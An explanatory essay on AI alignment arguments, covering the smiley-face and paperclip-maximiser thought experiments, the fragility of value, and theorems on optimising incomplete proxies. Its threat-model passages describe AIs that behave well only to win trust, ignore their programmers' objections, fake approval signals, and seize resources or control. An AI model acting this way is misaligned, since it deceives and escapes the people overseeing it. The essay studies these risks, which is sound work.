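While the machine is weak, the difference hardly matters. It can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never frown at it for making one. A powerful machine searches through everything it could build and chooses whatever scores highest. If a happy person scores 0.98 and some strange object scores 0.99, it will choose the object, even if people would almost never come across one by chance. The objects would be small because that allows more smiles from the same matter. By then, the trainers' disapproval counts for very little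 under the learned rule compared with the vast number of smileys.

The arithmetic shows that the examples don't determine the rule, but not how likely a learner is to choose a wrong one. Nearly all of those $2^{924}$ rules are arbitrary lists of exceptions that no practical learning method would pick. The same count also applies to recognising cats, which machines now do well. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think that the rule for "happiness" or "smile" is harder to get right than the rule for "cat".

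His reason is that people use their other values to draw the boundaries of such concepts, often without noticing. Someone sorting paintings would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone specifying what a superintelligence should produce would not want a painted smile to count, because the purpose is different. New technology also produces cases that nobody considered when labelling the examples. Pictures of the living and the dead from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether doctors may switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because no ancient Greek was on life support.

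*Magical Categories* adds that a perfect rule for smiles wouldn't help much. If the machine learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, it could still remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and copy them. The machine would have classified everything correctly, and the fault would lie in using smiles as a proxy for happiness.

### The network that was supposed to detect tanks

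Both the draft chapter and *Magical Categories* illustrate the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tries it on new ones, it does no better than chance. All the tank photographs come from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, and the network has learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact".

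The tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, collects versions of the story going back to 1992 and finds that they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American or Soviet or plywood, and the clue is clouds, shadows, the time of day or the way someone developed the film. The essay traces the story to a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that the speaker's network might only be distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The talk was probably about research by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Their group's earlier work had used a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness, and Kanal recalled that the method worked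 well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

The same essay quotes a better-sourced example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A friend in Italy had trained an early neural network to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one group usually had a single whole note in a bottom corner of the page, where the other had four quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the network had been using this difference to tell them apart.

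So learning systems do sometimes learn the wrong feature, and Yudkowsky's general point doesn't depend on the tank story. But the story is also a poor match for the smiley-face example because the imaginary network's users discover its failure as soon as they give it new photographs. Yudkowsky's superintelligence performs extremely well, and nothing looks wrong until it is too powerful to stop.

### Telling a smiley from a person, and preferring the person

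In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

This argument confuses whether the machine can tell a smiley face from a happy person with whether its goal favours the happy person. Yudkowsky's message of 12 June 2006 had already granted that a superintelligence could tell them apart. A program can detect that two images differ by comparing them pixel by pixel, but the images don't show which one is good, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

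Hibbard's 2001 design shows how a machine could have the ability and lack the preference. In this design, fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then build the resulting recogniser into a far more intelligent machine. The intelligent machine may come to model people much better than the recogniser does, but the recogniser still determines the reward. Such a machine could correctly predict both that a galaxy of smileys would horrify its makers and that the recogniser would give the smileys a very high score.

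Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. His question about how a network would classify a smiley face appeared beside a story about a network that couldn't recognise tanks. A reader could easily conclude that he was predicting a failure of recognition, and "fooled" would be a fair word for that.

Hibbard gave a better answer in his last message, of 15 June. People agree very widely about what is and isn't a human being, and they rely on such agreement whenever they talk to one another. If a sufficiently intelligent machine is reinforced for classifying things the way people do, it will learn to do so, and it will exclude molecular smileys because people exclude them. This puts human judgment into the goal, so greater intelligence would help.

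Yudkowsky thought the revised design only moved the problem. The machine would be reinforced by signs of agreement, which it could also manufacture, for instance by building molecular loudspeakers that play "Yes! Good job!" The design is also partly circular, because the people whose agreement counts are those the machine currently recognises as people. If it began to recognise other things as people, signs of agreement from those things would help determine what else it counted as a person.

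Yudkowsky was too quick, though, to say that the revision made no relevant difference. He explained the disaster by saying that nobody corrects the machine about smileys while it is young. But a machine that kept learning would be corrected when it made its first few smileys, provided that people could still object effectively. Yudkowsky assumed that by then it would be too late. It might not be if machines gain power slowly. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher who followed the 2003 exchange, had already suggested that the two sides differed over how fast the change would come.

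### Whether such a machine would be too incoherent to be dangerous

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore sided with Hibbard. He argued that a machine that interpreted "maximise human pleasure" as an instruction to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to ever become powerful.

Rob Bensinger replied in 2013 that this overlooks the possibility that the machine might understand perfectly well what people meant and be indifferent to it. A paperclip maximiser would have reason to form accurate beliefs about what people want, if only to predict what they would do to stop it, but having those beliefs is different from sharing people's goals.

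Bensinger argued that telling the machine to do what we mean is not a short cut, because building a machine that cares about its programmers' intentions is the whole problem. He accepted that such a machine would be safe. But the programmers must write the goal for an early, limited version of the machine, which he called the seed, and their own imperfect understanding shapes that goal. The superintelligence that grows from the seed will judge every later change by it. By the time the machine understands human values better than anybody, it has no reason to adopt them unless the seed's goal already directed it to. An instruction to become good once it is clever enough would also have to be in the seed, in a form the seed could use.

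His argument depends on a system acquiring its goal before it understands what people mean. That assumption looks less secure now, since developers of language models first give a system a good grasp of human meaning and then train it to follow instructions.

Loosemore returned to the subject in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2014), where he attacked what he called the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He proposed that designers include checking code to make the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans seemed to differ from their intentions. Yudkowsky had agreed in 2011 that some check of this kind was a very good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult people before acting would rewire their brains without first asking them.

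Yudkowsky's example treats approval as a quantity to maximise, which is different from a requirement to get permission first. But Loosemore is wrong to call adding that requirement "trivial". Somebody still has to specify what counts as asking and what counts as a free answer, and the definitions must hold up even when a yes would serve a very capable planner's goals. If safety depends on designers including the check and ranking it above efficiency, then intelligence alone doesn't make a system safe.

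Loosemore's main argument is that a superintelligent machine would know its reasoning could go wrong. Its programmers would also be telling it that the smiley plan came from a design error. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a machine with such a basic contradiction would have made similar blunders throughout its development and never become superintelligent. He thinks a superintelligent machine would more probably notice the problem and recommend a change to its own design.

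*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response on LessWrong, denies that Yudkowsky's scenario involves any such doctrine. The machine believes the protests and concludes that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody built it to do what its programmers want.

This seems right. A machine that knows it is fallible has a reason to check whether its plan will produce as many smileys as it expects. But it has no reason to give up on smileys unless its goal refers to what the programmers intended. Similarly, people don't contradict themselves when they use contraception knowing that sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring.

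Loosemore also thought that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were imagining a rigid logical system with one explicit goal, and that nobody had ever built such a system with anything like human intelligence. In his view, the roughly seven billion human minds work differently, deciding what to do by balancing a very large number of weak constraints. He expected machines built the same way to be far more stable. Such a machine may well be less prone to following one badly worded instruction to a disastrous result, but its behaviour would still depend on which constraints it had acquired.

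### Whether Yudkowsky attacked the proposal that Hibbard made

A later complaint on LessWrong is that Yudkowsky refuted a weaker proposal than Hibbard's. Hibbard wanted machines to value happiness, but Yudkowsky came to describe the result as a utility function of "smiles". According to the complaint, Yudkowsky never seriously considered that a good enough learner might learn a sound concept of happiness from all the evidence Hibbard meant to give it.

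The quotations partly support this. The extract in *Magical Categories* stops just before Hibbard turns to predicting people's future happiness. The extract in the 2006 draft includes that part but stops before he suggests that machines should also value measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth. A reader who saw only the extracts would think the proposal was cruder than it was. But Yudkowsky's 2003 mannequin example responded to faces, voices and body language together, so he had not always reduced the scheme to smiles.

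The fuller proposal has a subtler version of the same weakness. Experts can label only what they see and hear, so the rule that best predicts their labels may be "looks happy to the experts" instead of "is happy". The two rules give different answers whenever somebody convincingly pretends to be happy. A machine that maximised the appearance of happiness might fill the galaxy with very good fakes, though not with crude smileys, which no expert would accept. Measures of health and wealth are also proxies. The complaint therefore weakens the smiley-face example more than the argument it illustrates.

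### What each side got right

Yudkowsky was right that making a machine more intelligent does not by itself correct its goal, and that good behaviour during development is weak evidence about what a machine will do once it has options its trainers never saw. But he claimed too much when he told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world. To support that claim, he would have had to predict which rule a future learning system would acquire, and he had shown only that a disastrous rule could fit the examples.

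Hibbard was right to expect that machines would become very good at recognising people and their expressions, and his move from a fixed recogniser to one that people keep correcting was an improvement. In his 2003 critique, he also predicted that the corporations and governments paying for the largest AIs would decide what those AIs valued, whatever the researchers intended, but the smiley-face example overshadowed this concern. Even a perfect method for giving a machine a goal would not help much if the people choosing the goal wanted only profit or military power.

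Both men came to doubt their first designs. In June 2006, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI*, his earlier plan for a safe machine, that he would still call correct. Hibbard said he was not sure his 2001 scheme would fail, but that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it.

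## Why a maximiser would make many copies of a small object

The smiley faces in Yudkowsky's example are tiny, and there are enough of them to fill a galaxy. Both features follow from simple arithmetic if the machine's score is the number of objects that count as smiles. Suppose it has a mass $M$ of matter to work with, and each object needs a mass $m$. The most it can make is

$$N = \frac{M}{m}$$

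The machine can raise $N$ by acquiring more matter or by putting less into each object, so it looks for the smallest object that still counts under its rule. A smiling person weighs about 70 kilograms. If a face-shaped structure weighing a trillionth of a kilogram (roughly as much as a human cell) also counts, the matter in one person is enough for $70 / 10^{-12} = 7 \times 10^{13}$ of them, or 70 trillion. A structure of a million carbon atoms would be about 50 million times lighter still.

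The objects would also be alike. Suppose each copy of a design earns $s$ points and uses a mass $m$. If the points simply add up, the design with the highest $s/m$ earns the most points per kilogram, so the maximiser does best by using all its matter for that design. Writers on AI risk call this *tiling*, meaning that all available space and matter is filled with copies of one small structure.

A maximiser has to economise on energy as well as matter. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the machine's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Replacing a clip that crumbles takes energy, so the best design has to be durable as well as small. The definition also gives the machine a reason to delay making clips. If the clips could last 10 billion years, spending the first 1,000 years on research and expansion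 would lose only a ten-millionth of the total, and might gain far more.

### Where the paperclips came from

The LessWrong wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* traces the idea to a message from Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. An early published version is in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which first mentions making paperclips as an example of an arbitrary goal that a superintelligence could have. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake" in designing a goal system, and the resulting AI turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

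Some people found it hard to remember that such a machine would want paperclips for their own sake. In a mailing-list exchange of February 2004, Keith Henson, an American engineer, suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and finally give up on fastening papers and make magnetic media. A stationery company might reason this way because its customers want their papers kept in order, but keeping papers in order is not part of a paperclip maximiser's goal.

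People can also disagree about how the machine in the story got its goal. *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, explains the two possibilities with a man called John and an AI called Mary. John may ask Mary for the wrong thing, which AI researchers call *outer misalignment*. Or he may ask for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, but Mary makes mountains of paperclips instead, because some quirk of her design and training made her like them. Researchers call this *inner misalignment*.

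According to the *Squiggle Maximizer* article, Yudkowsky later said that he meant the paperclip maximiser to illustrate a failure in which people try to give an AI a sensible goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. He pictured molecules that happened to be shaped like paperclips, and now prefers to call them "squiggles". Many readers took the example as a warning about foolish orders, which was reasonable, since a mistake in designing a goal system sounds more like a badly chosen goal than an accident of training.

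The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Better wording, or a machine that works out what people meant, could prevent the first. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could enlist a superintelligence to help determine the real intention behind their request. Neither remedy would prevent the second kind, in which training has produced a machine that understands the request but pursues a different goal.

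It is less obvious why training should produce a goal as simple as squiggles. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described a possible reason in 2024, without endorsing it. Intelligence involves compressing knowledge into simpler patterns, and the same pressure might simplify an AI's goals. Under the simplest goals, an outcome's value would be the sum of scores from many small, separate things. If the AI already behaved well only to win people's trust, training might not correct the change, because the AI would behave the same way whatever it wanted. Ngo compared the process to the reasoning of utilitarians who start out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness and end up valuing only pleasure.

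One reader objected that a dog seems to have more complicated goals than a paramecium, and a human more complicated goals than a dog. This is a good objection, because a cleverer mind may represent each thing more compactly but can also think of many more things to want. When asked for odds, Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He had never considered the number before, and said it could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He also said it would not shock him if their goals turned out far more complicated than ours.

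### Four assumptions behind the picture

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that the paperclip maximiser brings in a good deal of structure that people easily overlook:

- The value of the outcome, by the AI's standards, is proportional to the resources it uses.
- The AI cares equally about all times and places, without limit.
- Its values have only one component.
- That component is an object it can make over and over again.

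An AI could have strange values without fitting this description. Carlsmith's alternative to the first assumption is an AI that gets 99 per cent of its possible utility from a small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. Suppose it can get the 99 per cent by cooperating with people, or can try to seize everything and end up with nothing if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. A paperclip maximiser that had been promised a millionth of all resources would make the same attempt if its chance of success were above one in a million. But if they were so powerful that they could not fail, both AIs would take everything, because even the first would gain the last 1 per cent of its utility.

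A limit on the score doesn't guarantee restraint either. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car seems pointless. But the AI can never be quite certain of the first, and a 0.9999 chance of success beats a 0.999 chance. If each car has an independent 1 in 10 chance of somehow failing to count, the probability that at least one of $n$ cars succeeds is

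$$P(n) = 1 - 10^{-n}$$

Each extra car raises this a little, so the AI always has a reason to paint another. If its doubts were about something common to all the cars, such as whether it had understood the word "pink", more cars would not help. It might then use the spare matter to build sensors and computers for checking, or defences for the cars it already had.

A small penalty for each car would stop the painting. At 0.001 points per car, the AI would stop at three, because the fourth would add only 0.0009. But somebody would have to define the penalty so that it covered everything people minded losing, and Arbital warns that an AI told to keep its side effects low might go to strange extremes to eliminate them. Another suggestion is to let the AI accept any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95. The AI could then paint one car and stop, but it could also choose a plan that scores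 0.99999999, or even one that involves building a second AI that maximises.

Limits in time offer more protection. An AI that cared only about the number of paperclips in existence this week would have no use for other galaxies, since it could not reach them in time, or for a takeover that needed years of preparation. A takeover that needed only a day might still be attractive. Limits in space offer less protection. An AI that wanted one room to stay full of paperclips for ever could fill it in an afternoon, but it would then have a reason to keep guarding the room, and it could use matter from outside to do so.

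### Mixtures of objects and output that never repeats

Giving an AI several goals doesn't always produce a varied future. Suppose it gets 3 points for a paperclip and 2 for a staple of the same mass. If the points add, it makes only paperclips, even though it values staples too. It makes a mixture if each extra object of a kind adds less to the score than the one before. For example, if the score is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of resources spent on paperclips and staples, the best plan is to spend half on each. An AI with sixteen strange goals of this sort would make sixteen kinds of object, which would be no better for us than one kind.

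It would be much better for us if one of the goals was something people care about. Let $b$ now stand for the share that goes to people living good lives, and suppose the AI gives this goal a thousandth of the weight it gives paperclips:

$$U = \sqrt{a} + \frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{b}$$

The best plan then gives people about a millionth of everything, which would be a thousand galaxies if the AI controlled a billion. If the AI simply added up points, as in the staple example, people would get nothing unless good lives scored more points per kilogram than paperclips. So whether a slight concern for people would benefit them may depend on how the AI's values combine. In the discussion after his TED talk, Yudkowsky said that squiggles need only be one part of what an AI wants, as long as it never has enough of them. That explains why the AI would keep looking for more matter, but it doesn't show that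 it would leave none for its other goals.

Repetition matters less than the picture suggests. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely as one possible goal. The digits never settle into a repeating pattern, yet a universe devoted to calculating them would contain hardly anything that people value. It would probably look repetitive as well, since the best way to calculate them might be to fill space with copies of one efficient computer. The *Squiggle Maximizer* article similarly suggests that an AI whose only goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn all available mass into "computronium", the most efficient possible matter for computing. Whether endless copies of a happy mind would also be worthless is a harder question, because a happy mind may have value that a computer or a paperclip lacks.

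### What a worthless future requires

Yudkowsky has called the small size of the squiggles an obvious guess, based on the same economy that leads people to buy a biscuit for a dollar and not for a hundred thousand, so that they can afford more fun later. He has said that nothing else in his argument depends on the size, since squiggles of nickel as big as a solar system would be just as worthless to us. His point is that the objects have no value even to someone with a very broad idea of what is valuable. In the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the page *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* names no object and predicts only that an AI would consume the Earth for resources "in pursuit of some end".

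An AI doesn't need an unlimited appetite to ruin the future. Suppose it wanted a single warehouse of paperclips and killed everyone to prevent interference. It could leave the galaxies untouched, but nobody would be left to do anything good with them unless other intelligent life existed somewhere. An unlimited appetite makes disaster more likely because it gives the AI a reason to want everything and to take large risks to get it. But for the future to be worthless, the AI only has to gain lasting control or remove everyone who might have done better, and then make or leave behind almost nothing of value.

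Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that even paperclip production would have to be so empty. Machines that worked together on it might form lasting partnerships and communities, with something that functioned like love or friendship, and they might wonder whether there was iron beyond the solar system. Evolution selected only for reproduction and still produced music and science. Arun adds that unless a central authority kept enforcing the goal, machines that put slightly more energy into copying themselves would spread by natural selection.

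This is a fair challenge to the assumption of lasting control. Unlike evolution, though, a capable paperclip maximiser could foresee the same drift and would have every reason to prevent it, for instance by checking each copy of itself for changes. Friendship and wonder would also last only while they helped production. For example, a machine that had already found all the useful iron would gain nothing from further curiosity about it.

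Carlsmith has a different worry about the example. Paperclips have almost nothing to do with human values, so even fairly mild optimisation for them produces very little that people want. He suggests instead imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It might behave much as its makers hoped in a wide range of situations, and the paperclip example doesn't show how hard such an AI would have to optimise before its odd ideas led to disaster.

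## What it means for value to be fragile

An AI whose idea of helpfulness is only slightly odd tests the fragility thesis better than one that wants paperclips. Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* are closer to the first kind. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one, and asks what it would do with the universe.

### Three minds with one thing missing

A mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would find the best experience it could and replay it forever.

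Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy most, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky describes it as having become its own experience machine. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, and asked whether you would plug in for life. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Some of the reluctance may just be distrust of the machine or attachment to their current lives. Still, most people would rather have friends who like them than friends who convincingly pretend to, even if they could never tell the difference.

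The last of the three examples is a mind with every human value except that it gives no weight to conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of variety, contact with reality or consciousness would leave the future with no value, but he grants that not every loss would. These three are unusual because they affect how much other goods are worth. A friendship that nobody experiences, or that exists only as a feeling, has lost most of what made it good. By contrast, if people stopped caring about adventure, which is on Frankena's list of goods, friendship and knowledge would be worth about as much as before. The three therefore behave more like factors in a multiplication than items in a sum, and Forethought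 has also modelled the value of the future as a product of factors. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that a few such conditions exist, but much weaker evidence that a mistake about anything else would leave the future with no value.

### Fragility and disagreement after reflection

Carlsmith gave a more general definition in 2024. Value is fragile if, for any two value systems that differ at least slightly, a future intensely optimised for one will be quite low in value according to the other.

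This definition mentions neither humans nor AIs, so it could apply between two people. It also applies in both directions. If an AI with slightly wrong values would build a future that people found nearly worthless, the AI might find the future people would build just as worthless. Carlsmith points out that the AI would then have more to gain from seizing control, even if it was far from sure of succeeding.

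Carlsmith separates the question of whether value is fragile from the question of whether people who differ slightly now would still differ after reflection. Suppose two friends disagree a little about how much solitude matters. They might come to agree after long reflection, and then their present disagreement would do no harm, provided that whoever shaped the future reflected first. Or they might still disagree slightly, which would also be harmless if each could be happy in the other's ideal future. Each would regard the other's ideal future as nearly worthless only if they still disagreed and value was also fragile. Carlsmith does not try to settle whether people would still differ or whether value is fragile, and he asks for more exact work on the conditions under which it would be fragile.

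### Turner and Wentworth on what to measure

In a review of an essay by Katja Grace and the long discussion that followed it, Alex Turner argued that "is value fragile?" is an incomplete question. Grace, an AI risk researcher, doubted that small errors would lose everything. Turner treats fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes, by human standards, when something at the start changes. In his view, the answer therefore depends on what changes and what process follows.

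The same flawed description of human values may lead to very different results in a maximiser than in a quantilizer, which optimises less hard. The results also depend on the surrounding society. Turner suggests that recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, would have done less harm in a society that already managed such technology well.

He thought many people arguing about Grace's essay were talking past each other for this reason. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over quickly will say that value is fragile, while someone who expects gradual change, with many roughly well-behaved systems that people keep correcting, will say that it isn't. They may agree completely about human values and disagree only about how AI will develop.

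John Wentworth, another AI researcher, had argued in a comment on Grace's essay that whether a small error is disastrous depends on how the size of an error is measured. Two things that are close together in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and vice versa. For example, a sleeping patient and a dead one may look almost the same on camera.

Wentworth wanted to keep the process out of the definition so that one answer could apply to many scenarios. He proposed comparing two utility functions over states of the world and asking when the best state the agent can reach by one is also nearly the best by the other. Turner agreed that this was basically what he had in mind, though he hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

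At least one easy theorem supports Wentworth's point, and Turner's review mentions a version of it. Let $f$ be the correct rating of each outcome and $g$ the AI's rating, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The AI picks the outcome $x$ that it rates highest, while the best outcome is really $x^*$. Then

$$f(x) \ge g(x) - \varepsilon \ge g(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge f(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

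Value isn't fragile if the distance between an AI's values and people's values is measured by the AI's largest rating error. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the AI is never wrong by more than 0.01, people lose at most 0.02, however powerful the AI becomes.

Cross and colleagues obtained the opposite result for a measure based on how often the ratings disagree. In their model, both the world and the ratings vary continuously. Suppose testers sample outcomes and establish that the AI's rating is within 0.01 of theirs in all but one case in a million. Cross and colleagues proved that, whatever people value, some AI utility function passes this test and still drives human value to its minimum under enough optimisation. To build one, they take the human ratings and add a spike at the worst outcome, so that the AI rates it as the best, and they make the spike thinner if the test is stricter.

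They concede that such a function isn't a natural product of training, and that they have shown only that it exists. Estimating how likely it is would require knowing which functions training favours. A general preference for simple functions doesn't settle this, because the probability it gives to any particular function depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Together, the two results present a practical difficulty, because sampling can show that disagreements are rare, but the reassuring theorem requires a limit on the largest disagreement anywhere, including in situations nobody has thought to test.

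### A budget split among three goods

A small example shows how much depends on the details. Suppose the world has a budget of 1 to divide among three goods, in amounts $x$, $y$ and $z$. Consider two possible ways in which the goods might combine into overall value:

$$V_1 = \sqrt[3]{xyz} \qquad\qquad V_2 = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} + \sqrt{z}$$

In both cases the best plan is to spend a third on each good. An optimiser with slightly wrong values will choose some other split. The table gives the percentage of the best possible value that remains.

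| The optimiser's mistake | Cube root of the product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| It weights the goods 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 instead of equally | 95 | 96 |
| It leaves out one good | 0 | 82 |
| It simply adds up the amounts, with weights 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 | 0 | 58 |

Wrong weights do little damage in either case. With the product, the optimiser allocates 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a value of about 0.317 (the cube root of 0.032), when the best possible is 0.333. Halving the error in the weights cuts the loss from about 5 per cent to about 1. Wentworth's sketch of a general explanation is that a smooth function is almost flat near its highest point, so a small step away from the best plan loses very little value, except in directions where the function curves sharply.

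If the optimiser leaves out one of the three goods, it spends half the budget on each of the other two. If value is the product of the three goods, the result is zero. If value is the sum of their square roots, the result is $\sqrt{2}$ out of a possible $\sqrt{3}$, or about 82 per cent. The contrast grows with the number of goods, since an optimiser that left out one of 30 goods would keep 98 per cent of the sum but none of the product.

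The last row of the table may be the most surprising. Its optimiser values all three goods almost equally, but it still puts everything into the one with the slightly higher weight, just as the AI that valued both paperclips and staples made only paperclips.

Cross and colleagues have a theorem about mistakes of this kind, in which the AI cares about everything people care about but trades one thing off against another differently. Such an AI will always end up at a point where no good can increase unless another decreases, but it could be any such point, including the one people like least. In the example, the worst of these points puts everything into one good, which is worth 0 by the first formula and 58 per cent of the best value by the second. Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served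 and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it might serve as many meals as possible and give up customer satisfaction entirely.

Turner's point about the process also applies here. If the goods multiply and the budget is divided at random, with every split equally likely, the world keeps 71 per cent of the best value on average, whereas a perfect optimiser that leaves out one good keeps none. The flawed optimiser could also reach 96 per cent of its own highest score by spending 0.48 of the budget on each of the goods it knows about. If the remaining 0.04 went to the missing good, the world would keep 63 per cent of the best value. To gain the last 4 per cent of its score, the optimiser would have to move that 0.04 to the goods it knows about, which would reduce the value to zero.

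So value can be fragile to one kind of error and robust to another, and which errors matter depends on how goods combine. Real human values are probably a mixture. People can live well without some of the things they value, but a life without consciousness would be far worse than a good life.

### When leaving something out is bound to do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out general conditions under which an incomplete goal leads to disaster. In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Utility $U$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a cost function $C$, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designers give a robot a proxy for $U$ that depends on only some of the attributes, and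 the robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

If the robot's changes to the world eventually settle down, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the amounts of these four things, and the squares of those amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

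Suppose the system starts with 4 each of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and none of them can fall below zero. At first it can use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, it can improve its score only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. Because the proxy worked very well at first, someone who checked only the early results would have had good reason to continue.

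A total of 14.1 is disappointing, but it isn't a catastrophe. The main theorem concerns cases in which the result can be as bad as you like. It requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is *compact*. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worse than $u$. The theorem also requires that at least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough. Under these conditions, pursuing the proxy to its limit will bring utility down to $u$ or below, whatever level $u$ you choose and whichever attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse: if the set is not compact for some $u$, then at least one incomplete proxy escapes this guarantee.

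In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two goods, such as happiness and beauty, where utility is $x + y$ and the limit on resources is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best plan gives about 3.32 of each. If the optimiser maximises only happiness and beauty can't fall below zero, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the optimiser leaves the world worse off. The loss is large only when the missing good can go far below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, total utility would end at about −5.7.

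In another respect compactness is too demanding, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can do great harm even then. For example, the value of the three goods that multiply can never be less than zero, but leaving one of them out still destroys all of it.

Neth suggests a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It applies to a good that the proxy leaves out, and it holds if today's world has some of that good and every possible world with the minimum of it is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually make the world worse than it is now. The condition requires only a ranking of outcomes, not exact numbers, so it avoids much of the doubt about whether real people have utility functions.

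Actual Balance also shows that a future can be much worse than the best one and still better than the present. In the example where the square roots of the goods add, a world that uses only half its budget, divided equally among the goods, has a value of 1.22. An optimiser that used the full budget but ignored one of the goods would raise this to 1.41, out of a possible 1.73. Humanity uses a tiny fraction of the resources that a superintelligence might reach, so an incomplete goal could in principle produce a great improvement, provided the missing values are of the kind that add.

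### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two remedies, one of which is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is. A suitable proxy then rises only when true utility does. But it is hard to get a robot to preserve many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people choose the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the robot works on those. This guarantees improvement for a time if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to respond. If it might waste them, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could do enormous damage for a tiny gain in its score.

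The two remedies work best together. At each step, the robot trades between the attribute that matters most at the margin and the one that matters least, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the three goods start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The robot first evens out the largest and the smallest, giving 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. It then evens out the 0.3 and one of the others, and continues until each good has a third of the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this method reaches the best possible state, given the compactness condition and some assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

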